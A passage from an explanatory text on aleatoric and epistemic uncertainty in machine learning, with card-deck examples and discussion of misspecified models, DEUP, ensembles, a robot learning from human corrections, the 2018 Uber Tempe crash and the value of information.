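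The 25% model is exactly as far from the truth, so the posterior doesn't converge on a single model. The odds drift at random, and over a very long run the agent may swing from near-certainty in one composition to near-certainty in the other. If the deck were 60% black, the 75% model would be closer, at 0.08 bits from the truth compared with 0.40 bits for the 25% model. A typical run of 60 black cards and 40 red would then give odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of the 75% model.

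*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same behaviour in machine learning, where forecasts converge on the best available model but still do not fit the data. It also cites a 2012 proof by Kleijn and van der Vaart that a 95% interval from a misspecified posterior may contain the best parameter value more or less than 95% of the time.

The harm this does depends on how the agent uses the forecast. An agent that only has to name a colour loses nothing on a half-black deck, because black wins as often as red. If it has to buy the bet, it will pay almost €15 for something worth €10.

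### Why disagreement between models misses the error

By the hundredth card, the agent has practically all its weight on one model, so there is no disagreement left to measure. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual epistemic estimates for neural networks have the same gap. Their argument starts from a standard result about squared error:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

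If we train a network many times, each with new data and a new random start, the variance is the spread of the predictions around their average, and the bias is the distance from that average to the truth. Ensembles and similar methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from the spread of predictions, so a mistake that every network makes adds to the bias but doesn't change the estimate.

The bias does affect the aleatoric figure. The noise output of a network such as Kendall and Gal's reflects its typical squared error, which includes the bias as well as the noise, so part of the model's error is counted as randomness in the world. A user who takes the aleatoric figure to be irreducible will then not try to remove an error that a better model could remove. With Deck C, the aleatoric figure is too low instead, at 0.811 bits rather than 1. Neither composition on the agent's list has an adjustable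 noise level, so the estimate cannot increase to include the error.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the effect on simulated data with a single input between 0 and 1. Below 0.4, the true curve oscillates quickly and the data have almost no noise, while above 0.4 the curve is simple and the noise is large. A method that separated the two kinds of uncertainty should estimate mostly epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and mostly aleatoric uncertainty above it. Their ensemble failed to recover the curve below 0.4 because of regularisation, techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Yet its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low, and its estimate of noise was much too high. The researchers found the same problem in a real dataset and with other methods.

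Jiménez and colleagues accept that many large neural networks can approximate almost any function, so their model class contains the truth, but point out that regularisation and limited data still pull the trained network away from it. Lahlou and colleagues similarly note that training can reach fewer functions in practice than the network could represent in principle. This is not strictly misspecification if the true function belongs to the class, but it distorts the estimate of epistemic uncertainty in the same way. It may be easier to fix, though. Lahlou and colleagues note that extra examples where the bias is large can change which functions the network is able to learn, whereas more cards cannot add a third composition to the agent's list for deck C.

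Jiménez and colleagues also argue that the methods underestimate the variance itself. A network's predictions depend on the data it was trained on and on random features of training, such as the starting point. The members of a standard ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the random features. To capture both sources of variance, the researchers drew 20 datasets from the same simulated source and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across these networks than within a standard ensemble of ten. Every other method they tested also underestimated the variance, including ensembles whose members trained on random resamples of the data.

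They therefore advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. That matches their experiments, but it is only a rule of thumb, because under Kleijn and van der Vaart's result a misspecified posterior can be too wide as well as too narrow.

### How to detect a wrong set of models

Counting the black cards is a predictive check, which compares the data with a model's predictions. Jiménez and colleagues recommend testing for bias on held-out data, or asking someone who knows the subject.

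Whether a check reveals that the model is wrong depends on what the user compares. In the simulation above, the inflated noise figure widens the network's predicted ranges, so roughly the right share of outcomes should fall inside them. Counting only those outcomes would probably find nothing wrong, but plotting the errors against the input would show that the network predicts too high for some inputs and too low for others.

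The result of a check also depends on sample size. Five black cards in ten draws would give the agent little reason to doubt its models, because a deck that is 75% black gives five or fewer about 8% of the time. With an enormous sample, almost any model will fail some check. Lahlou and colleagues quote the statistician George Box's remark that "All models are wrong, but some are useful", so a user has to decide how large a discrepancy matters. Held-out data also usually come from the same source as the training data, so a classifier of studio photographs can pass every test on such photographs and still fail on ones taken through a scratched lens.

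Novelty detection deals with that last problem. It flags new inputs that lie far from the training inputs, for instance by the Mahalanobis distance described in the previous section. It does not require the outcome, so it can give a warning before the system makes a mistake. It would not help with deck C, because every card is red or black, like all the cards before it, and the error is in the probabilities.

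Jiménez and colleagues argue more generally that distance-based methods do not account for systematic bias. They also cite an argument by Li and colleagues that distance in a network's internal representation differs from being outside the training distribution. A network that has learned to ignore some feature of its inputs can place two very different inputs close together in that representation.

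Lahlou and colleagues propose measuring the error itself. In Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), a second model learns to predict how badly the main model will do on each input. Its training examples are mistakes that the main model made on data it had not trained on. The method then subtracts an estimate of the noise:

u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

Here e(x) is the predicted error for input x, a(x) is the noise, and u(x) estimates how much worse the main model does than the best possible predictor. u(x) includes bias, because a mistake adds to e(x) whether or not other models would share it. For the agent that believes deck C is 75% black, the error is 1.21 bits a card and the noise is 1 bit, so u(x) is 0.21 bits. This equals Berk's distance and is about 1,700 times the epistemic figure in the table.

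The answer is only as accurate as the noise estimate. If the agent subtracted its own aleatoric figure of 0.811 bits, it would get 0.40 bits, nearly twice the correct value. Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating noise from repeated trials on the same input, as biologists do with replicate experiments. Where that is impossible, they set the noise to zero and treat the result as an upper bound. With a single deck, enough repeated draws to measure the noise would also reveal the deck's composition, so the agent would not need DEUP. The method makes more sense when there are many different inputs and errors on some help predict errors on others.

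Lahlou and colleagues show the benefit with a toy problem. They fitted a Gaussian process, which returns a curve with a band of uncertainty around it, to points at the two ends of a range. In the middle, the true curve ran well outside the band. When they added five points and refitted, the band shrank to almost nothing everywhere, with no sign of how wrong the first fit had been. DEUP learned from the first fit's errors and gave wider bands, which the researchers consider more reasonable.

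With a fixed dataset, the user must set some examples aside to measure these errors. When a system chooses its own examples, Lahlou and colleagues use each new one twice, first to measure the current model's error and then to train the next model. The error on an example usually falls once the model has trained on it, so the error predictor also needs information about the training data, such as how densely they cover the area around the input. The researchers' tests confirmed that the input alone was not enough.

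Jiménez and colleagues grant that predicting the error with a second model is robust to bias, but they consider that model a burden to train and maintain. The second model can also be wrong. It has no data to learn from in conditions where nobody has recorded an outcome, and those are often the conditions where a user most needs the warning.

### A robot that learns the wrong lesson

An agent's models of what people want can also all be wrong. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that works beside a person and learns from her corrections. She pushes the arm away because it comes too close to her. The robot's models of her preferences include distance from the table but not distance from people, and her push happens to bring the arm nearer to the table. The robot infers that she wants the arm lower, and moves closer to the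 table from then on.

The robot scores each possible path by a weighted sum of features, such as height above the table. After a push, it compares the new path's features with the old path's and adjusts the weights to favour the change. Almost any push alters some feature the robot knows, so it nearly always learns something. Keeping a probability distribution over the weights would not solve the problem. As with deck C, the robot would work out which of its hypotheses was best without checking whether any of them was good.

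Bobu and colleagues add a confidence parameter, β, which reflects how efficient the push was. They estimate it as

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary. A person who wanted the arm lower would push it straight down. The actual push would then be close to the gentlest one, and β would be large. A sideways push is a wasteful way to lower an arm, so β is small. In effect, this is a predictive check on a single push.

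The robot converts β into a probability that the push concerned a feature in its model. The researchers based this conversion on corrections from twelve people whose aims they had assigned. β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the relevant feature. The lower the probability, the less the robot changes its weights, and at zero it doesn't change them at all.

In a user study, twelve participants corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup to a table. The arm held the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot's model lacked the feature that needed correcting. In those tasks, the robot's path was significantly closer to the desired one when it used β than when it learned fully from every push. In the other tasks there was no significant difference, so using β did not noticeably slow useful learning. Participants also reported fewer unintended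 changes with β, though they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

The twelve participants were aged 18 to 30 and came from a university campus, and ten had a technical background. The study tested the height and angle of the cup, so the example of a person who wants more space is supported only by the recorded corrections. A low β also only keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson. The robot still does not represent distance from people, so it will keep coming too close.

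*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to complete demonstrations and found cases where it fails. Twelve people guided the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot's hypotheses covered efficiency, the table and a laptop, but not people's bodies. From one starting position, its confidence was appropriately low for every hypothesis. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and from such a path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

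The researchers regard this as a fundamental problem for large sets of hypotheses, because almost any single demonstration will fit at least one of them. Only many varied demonstrations can show that no hypothesis fits them all. Enlarging the model class makes it more likely to contain the truth, but also makes it harder to notice when it does not. An agent that allowed every composition from 0% to 100% would handle deck C correctly, but no count of black cards could reveal that the dealer had stopped shuffling, because every count would fit some composition.

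Confidence can also be low when the robot has the relevant feature but misjudges how people will act. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup near the table, most lowered it gradually. By the robot's formula, the ideal path dropped to the table at once and stayed there, so the demonstrations looked like poor attempts. The robot needed all twelve demonstrations to identify the aim clearly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β does not show whether the robot is missing a concept or has the wrong model of how people act.

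### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timed record of how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

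| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately along the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
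| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, while the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software predicted an object's path by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the past positions. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still use such a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

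The NTSB does not discuss the crash in terms of misspecification, and the case is less clear-cut than deck C, because the software did have a category for pedestrians and could sometimes predict a crossing. But until the last moments, it predicted only that she would stay still or follow the left lane, and she was doing neither. If the software had only needed to choose between adequate models, four more seconds of data should have been enough to identify the right one, but they were not. The software repeatedly predicted that she would stay still, yet kept detecting her closer to the car's lane. Comparing those predictions with her later positions would have exposed the error, but each time the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

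The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second because the company worried about false alarms, and the operator received no alert during that second. When the second ended, the permitted level of braking could no longer prevent a collision. The design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually before hitting Herzberg at 39 mph.

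The wrong predictions were one cause among several. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, which removed a safeguard that did not depend on Uber's classifications.

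After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform in another situation they had not foreseen.

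## Is the line between the kinds fixed?

In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), the structural reliability engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued that the two terms have a clear meaning only within a particular model, and that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. According to Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, the engineers concluded that the label is a subjective choice, which modellers use to tell others which uncertainties they will try to reduce.

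### Noise that another measurement removes

Deck A is half black, so the player's uncertainty about the colour of the next card is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. Suppose the player notices that half of the cards have slightly darker backs, and that the dealer lays each card face down before taking bets. The player suspects a printing fault that links backs to colours. Either 90% of the dark-backed cards and 10% of the light-backed cards are black, or the other way round, and the player considers the two possibilities equally likely.

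The forecast for a dark-backed card is still 50%, and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit. But the player now has two models, each with an entropy of 0.469 bits for that card, so the usual entropy split gives 0.469 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.531 bits of epistemic. The deck is the same, and only the information the player uses has changed. The new label is still useful, because if one dark-backed card turns out to be black, the forecast for the next one rises to 82% and the total falls to 0.68 bits. The total would stay at 1 bit for a player who ignored the backs, however many cards they saw.

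Heiss and colleagues therefore say that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates a drawback of this with two classes that overlap when plotted against one feature and separate when plotted against two. The second feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the same data now have a larger space to cover and leave more of it empty. A hospital that adds a blood test to its risk model may tell apart patients who used to look identical, but it will have fewer past patients who match any new one.

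Whether a coin toss is pure chance depends on what the forecaster knows. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses it as an example of pure chance and states that no further context or training data would improve on a 50% forecast for a fair coin. That holds for a forecaster who knows only that the coin is fair. One who could measure the coin's speed, spin and height as it left the hand could in principle calculate how it would land. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* makes the same point about a die, which is random only relative to models that leave out the microscopic details. Likewise, a player who could follow every card through the shuffle would know the next card from deck A.

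The physicists add that this reasoning has limits, because some fundamental theories contain randomness. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, for example, no measurement could reveal when a particular atom will decay. So "aleatoric" covers both chance that nobody could remove and chance that a given model is not built to remove. The formulas treat the two alike, and the second is what matters for nearly everything an AI system predicts, from road traffic to hospital admissions.

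The label can also change during a project. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen considered engineers who gather information in stages. As long as the engineers might run another test, the remaining uncertainty is epistemic. When they decide to stop, it becomes aleatoric, and if somebody later thinks of a new test, it becomes epistemic again. Kirchhof and colleagues apply the argument to a chatbot that can ask its user to clarify an ambiguous prompt. Fauriat concludes more generally that the boundary is a decision about where to stop refining a model, not a property of the world. Gruber and colleagues conclude that what is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

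*It's all in your head* (2026) goes further and treats every probability as somebody's degree of belief, even when randomness causes the uncertainty. This is the position of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The distinction between the kinds of uncertainty can still be kept on this view, using de Finetti's own representation theorem. If an agent thinks that the order of a series of draws makes no difference to its probability, then by this theorem the agent's beliefs have the same form as beliefs about an unknown fixed chance. For deck A, the player's probability of two black cards in a row is 25%. For deck B it is 31.25%, because a black card on the first draw would raise the forecast for the second from 50% to 62.5%. The player can therefore tell the decks apart by asking whether one draw would change the forecast for the next, without making any claim about chance in the world.

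### Nine schools of thought

Kirchhof and colleagues found that researchers also disagree about what "epistemic" and "aleatoric" mean, so stating the model that the distinction is relative to does not resolve every difficulty. Their post lists nine schools of thought. Six of them define one of the two kinds, and these definitions conflict.

| Definition | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Epistemic: how many models still fit the data | almost none if only two models are left |
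| Epistemic: how much the remaining models disagree | at its maximum if one gives 0% and the other 100% |
| Epistemic: how far an input lies from the training data | depends on how many similar cases the system has seen |
| Epistemic: whatever is left after subtracting aleatoric | depends on the definition of aleatoric |
| Aleatoric: the error of the best model in the class, given unlimited data | includes error from a class that is too simple |
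| Aleatoric: how much outcomes vary for a given input | excludes that error |

The other three schools stop looking for a true division. One treats the terms as labels the practitioner chooses, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen did, and the other two would sort uncertainties by source or by task.

The first two definitions give opposite answers for a deck that is either all black or all red, an example Wimmer and colleagues used to argue against mutual information. The two possible models disagree as much as possible, but judged by the number of models left, the player has nearly finished learning.

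The two definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict when the model class is wrong. When an agent treats a half-black deck C as deck B, its models' average loss is 0.21 bits higher than that of the true probabilities. That gap is aleatoric on the "best model in the class" definition, since no amount of data removes it, but not on the "how much outcomes vary" definition. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that choosing a stronger model class can also reduce uncertainty, which would make the 0.21 bits epistemic.

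Even when people agree on the two parts, the parts may not add up to the total. The variance of a €20 bet on deck B splits into 75 and 25, but the corresponding standard deviations, about €8.70 and €5, add up to more than the whole bet's €10. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gruber and colleagues, who could not divide the width of a linear model's prediction interval into aleatoric and epistemic shares.

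Kirchhof and colleagues would keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough pointers, provided that anyone using the terms also says exactly what they mean and what the estimate is for. They prefer a separate estimator for each task. Experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues give this advice some support, since the best method for detecting wrong answers was not the best one for deciding when a system should decline to answer.

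### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) blame the confusion on a shortage of terms. Researchers want to discuss how uncertain a model is, how that would change with more data, how well the model predicts, and how much the data vary, but two terms are too few to distinguish all four. The paper proposes starting instead with the decision the agent has to make.

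Let z be the unknown quantity, a an action, and ℓ(a, z) the loss if the agent takes the action and z turns out to be the truth. An agent with beliefs p takes whichever action has the lowest expected loss, and its uncertainty is that lowest expected loss:

h[p] = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

where the average E uses the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error. The best number to name is the mean, and the expected squared distance from the mean is the variance. Now suppose the action is to state a probability for every outcome, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to what happens. The best statement is then the agent's honest beliefs, and their expected loss is the entropy. So variance and entropy, which section two treated as rival measures, are the uncertainties of agents with different jobs. A player who only has to name a colour,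 and loses 1 for a wrong answer, has an uncertainty of 0.5 for a 50% forecast and 0.25 for a 75% forecast. The result is an old one in decision theory, which Bickford Smith and colleagues consider underappreciated.

To divide the total, they ask how much of it would go away if the agent kept learning:

reducible part = h[beliefs now] − E[h[beliefs after unlimited data]]

Here the average is over the data that the real source would produce. The answer depends on the loss, the agent's learning method, and its policy for gathering data. Unlike the entropy split, this approach doesn't require a Bayesian agent or a set of models to average over.

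The agent does not know the real source, so it has to use its own models instead. For an agent that follows Bayes' rule and whose data would eventually settle which model is right, this substitution gives mutual information. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the estimate can be bad. The earlier deck, for example, is equally likely to be 50% or 100% black, and its first card has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the deck is all black, unlimited draws will remove all 0.81 bits. If it is half black, they will raise the entropy to 1 bit, a reduction of −0.19 bits. Mutual information is the average of these two reductions, 0.31 bits, which is wrong for either deck.

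The paper tests this on models simple enough for exact calculation, with between 1 and 1,000 training examples and 50 random repeats. The estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty was often poor when data were few, and improved as they accumulated. In some earlier experiments on small training sets, assuming that all of the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate. Yet systems that choose their training examples by mutual information learn faster than those that choose by total entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information is better at estimating how much the next example will teach a system about its parameters, which is all a system needs to know if it picks examples a few at a time. They do not claim that this holds in every case.

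They also argue that a model's uncertainty is not a reliable measure of its accuracy. If an agent becomes sure that deck C is 75% black when it is actually half black, the agent's uncertainty is lower than both its actual average loss and the deck's entropy. Writers who call both the agent's uncertainty and the deck's entropy "aleatoric" will not notice that the two differ.

Bickford Smith and colleagues want their view to replace the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It requires the user to specify a loss, which they admit can be hard. Data are also limited in practice, so they would estimate the reduction in uncertainty from a finite amount. The most important consequence may be that this reduction depends on how the agent gathers data. That dependence disappears only if the models include the truth, the updating is exact and the data cover all possible inputs densely.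 Otherwise, calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete without specifying how the data would be gathered.

### One bit that ordinary data cannot remove

Robin Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a proof of that dependence. The paper disputes a definition used throughout deep learning, which Kendall and Gal state as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data".

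The construction can be described with two decks of cards. Deck A is half black, and the player may watch the dealer draw from it as many times as they like. But the player bets on the colour of a card from deck B, which is all black or all red. A fair coin toss decided which, and had no effect on deck A. The player's uncertainty about the card's colour is 1 bit, and none of it is aleatoric, because anyone who knew how the coin landed would know the colour for certain. The mutual information between the coin and the card is therefore 1 bit. It is still 1 bit after a million draws from deck A, but seeing a single card from deck B would reduce it to zero.

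The inconsistency theorem is that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers measure it by mutual information, which makes the whole bit epistemic and the aleatoric part zero. But they define it as the part that vanishes with more training data, and more training data leave this bit untouched, so it is not epistemic under the definition. If there are only two kinds, the bit must then be aleatoric, which contradicts the measured value of zero. Keeping the definition means accepting "aleatoric" uncertainty that one observation eliminates, while keeping the measure means accepting epistemic uncertainty that no amount of training data reduces.

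Young's solution is to specify which data the agent could collect and divide uncertainty into three parts. The aleatoric part stays the same. The epistemic part splits into a *sample-reducible* share, which more of the same data would remove, and a *mechanism-reducible* share, which only data from a different source would remove.

| Bet on | Player watches | Aleatoric (bits) | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
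|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deck A | deck A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deck B | deck B | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0 |
| Deck B | deck A | 0.811 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Single-colour deck | deck A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A system that reports one epistemic figure for deck B gives no hint whether its user should collect more data or different data.

The case is extreme, since real training data usually include at least a few relevant examples. Young shows that with such data, the textbook definition is correct in the long run but may be of little use in practice. Suppose the deck in the bet is 10% or 90% black, and one draw in a thousand comes from it. By Young's bound, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty would remain, on average, after 780 draws. Drawing ten cards directly from that deck would leave less than 0.01 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

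Data can even increase epistemic uncertainty on average. Suppose the player bets on one coin, and the hidden fact is how a second coin, tossed separately, landed. Knowing the second coin would not help, so the one bit of uncertainty about the first is aleatoric. Then a machine announces whether the two coins match. The forecast is still 50%, but knowing the second coin would now settle the bet, so the whole bit has become epistemic. Like the dark backs for deck A, the announcement gave the player something to learn. Cards from decks A, B and C cannot have this effect, because once the player knows a deck's composition, past draws carry no further information about the next.

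Young found a smaller version of the effect in a simulation with Gaussian processes. Two candidate models agreed within the range of the training data but differed outside it in how far the curve could swing. As the training set grew from 2 points to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at a point just outside the range rose from 0.0166 to 0.0209 bits. It increased at every step (p < 4 × 10⁻¹⁰), though the rise was tiny in absolute terms. A plausible reason is that more data let each model extrapolate more sharply, making their disagreement clearer.

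This leads to a test of whether ordinary data help. If they cannot, the figure for epistemic uncertainty should never fall on average as data accumulate, so a significant fall shows that they do. The test reported a fall in all ten runs where ordinary data were useful and in none of the ten where they were useless. It cannot prove that data are useless, because learning might only be slow, and its guarantee holds only if the researcher knows the candidate models in advance.

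The results on ensembles matter more for working systems. In these experiments, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the version of the game where the deck is either 10% or 90% black, and the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.531 bits throughout. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.333 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end. They had learned from many such games, half with each deck, so the forecast with the lowest average loss was 50%, and every network learned to give it. An ensemble that properly represented the player's knowledge would have half its members at 10% and half at 90%, but good training removes that spread. The 50% forecast is also well calibrated, so the usual checks would not reveal the problem.

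When the data do not determine a unique best network, the ensembles fail differently. Young fitted linear models with 60 parameters to 20 data points, in ensembles of 256 models. Each model kept the part of its random starting values that the data did not constrain. The variance between models was therefore proportional to the square of the scale of those starting values, as a formula in the paper predicts with a median error of 1.9%. Doubling the starting scale quadruples the reported epistemic variance, even though it adds no knowledge.

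Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two regimes, so neither result shows that disagreement is worthless. In de Jong and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, disagreement closely tracked the accuracy lost through smaller training sets. But their training data all came from one source, so the experiment could only test the sample-reducible share. The mechanism-reducible share matters when a system operates in conditions unlike those of its training, and the evidence on it so far comes from Young's work on small artificial problems.

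Young anticipates the reply that nobody takes the textbook definition literally, and that "reducible" means reducible in principle by some data. Young answers that anyone who says this already accepts the paper's thesis that reducibility depends on the available data. Young also argues that people follow the literal definition in practice, whatever they say they believe. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, and researchers often validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. The tests by Heiss and colleagues and by de Jong and colleagues both work this way.

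### Does it help to fix the context?

A mathematical quantity can even change its label when the models, the data and the information stay the same. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) classify an ensemble's uncertainty by what its owner will do with the ensemble. Suppose half of the networks forecast 25% and half forecast 75%. An owner who will deploy one of them, without knowing which, faces 0.189 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.811 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. For an owner who will deploy the average forecast of 50%, the whole 1 bit is aleatoric, because the disagreement is now part of the entropy of a single forecast. In a third analysis, of how the members of a combined ensemble contribute to its expected loss, the disagreement is subtracted as useful diversity.

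Behind the example is a general result. Alamri and colleagues draw imaginary outcomes from the model's forecasts and calculate the loss that the true probabilities would have on them. They call the average the expected subjective risk, and it divides as follows:

expected subjective risk = bias + disagreement between models + average entropy

With logarithmic loss, the last two terms are the standard epistemic and aleatoric measures. With squared loss, they are the terms of the variance split. The bias is the distance between the averaged forecast and the truth, which the model cannot calculate from its own forecasts. On this account, the choice of loss determines the measure of uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues objected that mutual information changes when all forecasts shift by the same amount. Alamri and colleagues reply that this happens because logarithmic loss punishes errors near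 0% and 100% more heavily, and that a user who dislikes it should pick another loss.

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the distinction in a 2026 paper titled *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Alamri and colleagues, they attribute the current problems to limitations of the mathematical frameworks, not to the distinction itself, and hold that what counts as epistemic depends on the modelling assumptions. They therefore accept Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's main point but deny that it makes the distinction meaningless.

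In an earlier survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly treated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as relative to a context, which consists of the inputs, the possible outcomes, the model class and the process that generates the data. If the context changes, one kind can become the other, but within a single context the terms have a definite meaning.

That answers a good part of the criticism. Once the player has said whether the backs of the cards count as inputs, nobody can reasonably dispute whether deck A has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty or 0.469. The problem of the test the engineers might still run goes away if the context lists the tests they are able and willing to run. Young's case needs the same addition, because the split into three parts depends not only on the process that generated the training data but also on which other sources the agent could turn to.

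Other disagreements remain even when the context is fixed. Kirchhof and colleagues' example with two remaining models has a fixed context and includes the true model, yet the definitions still give opposite answers. Choosing between the definitions requires saying what the number is for, as Bickford Smith and colleagues and Alamri and colleagues do through the loss. Fixing the context also does not make an estimate equal the true value. For the deck that is 50% or 100% black, mutual information is 0.31 bits in every context that includes those two models, but more data will remove a different amount of uncertainty.

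The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is relative but not arbitrary. Two people who agree on the inputs, the models and their prior weights, the sources of data and how serious each error would be will get the same split. If they disagree about any of these, they can label the same uncertainty differently and both be right. This is a problem in practice because AI systems usually report aleatoric and epistemic figures without stating these assumptions.

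### Doubt among models and doubt about all of them

The context includes the model class, so the line between epistemic and model uncertainty can also move. An agent that considers only 25% and 75% black for deck C has a misspecified set of models if the deck is half black. If it adds a 50% model with equal prior weight, its uncertainty about the same deck becomes ordinary epistemic uncertainty. After seeing the 54 black and 46 red cards from the earlier example, it would assign the 50% model a posterior probability of more than 99.99%.

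The measured amounts also move, before anyone has drawn a card.

| Compositions considered, with equal weight | Forecast for black | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 75% | 50% | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% | 50% | 0.874 | 0.126 |
| every share from 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.721 | 0.279 |

The agent in the second row considers more models than the agent in the first, but its epistemic uncertainty figure is lower because the added model agrees with the average forecast. A user therefore cannot conclude from a low figure that the agent considers enough models.

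Researchers disagree about how to classify the resulting error. Jiménez and colleagues count bias as a reducible part of epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues don't count bias as uncertainty. They treat it as a check of the model against reality, so they see no failure when an ensemble's disagreement does not reflect it. Calling bias epistemic reminds engineers that a better model could help, but it gives the same name to errors that more data would correct and errors that only a different model class would correct.

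Widening the class of models does not necessarily eliminate model uncertainty. The third row of the table allows every composition but still assumes that the dealer shuffles. Fauriat observes that the standard remedies all work inside a given frame of analysis. Averaging over models covers a specified collection of them, sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions within a class, and even calibration compares forecasts with a reference class that somebody chose.

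The agent also cannot simply add "something else" to its list with a weight of 10%. Applying Bayes' rule requires a probability for the data under each model, and "something else" does not specify the probability of a black card. The agent could specify one, for instance by defining "something else" to mean that each card tends to repeat the colour of the last. But it would then have added one more definite model, and it would still be uncertain about whatever that model leaves out. At any given moment, the line lies between the possibilities under which the agent can assign probabilities to the next card and those under which it cannot.

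## When should an agent act, hedge or look for more information?

A player who may look at some cards before betting should treat decks A and B differently, even though the first forecast is 50% for both.

### The value of looking first

The *value of information* is the expected gain from being able to choose after an observation instead of before it:

value of information = E[max over a of E[payoff of a | observation]] − max over a of E[payoff of a]

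Here a is an action, such as naming black. The first term is the average payoff if the agent sees the observation and then takes its best action. The second is the highest average payoff it can get by choosing now.

If the player doesn't look at a card first, a bet on either deck pays €10 on average. Looking at a card from deck A is worth nothing, because the forecast stays at 50% and the average payoff stays at €10. Seeing a card from deck B raises the forecast for that card's colour to 62.5%. A bet on that colour then pays €12.50 on average, so looking at the card is worth €2.50. A player who knew deck B's composition would win 75% of the time and collect €15 on average, so looking at any number of cards is worth at most €5.

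| Seen before the bet | Expected payoff, deck A | Expected payoff, deck B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | €10 | €10 |
| one card | €10 | €12.50 |
| two cards | €10 | €12.50 |
| three cards | €10 | €13.44 |
| the whole deck | €10 | €15 |

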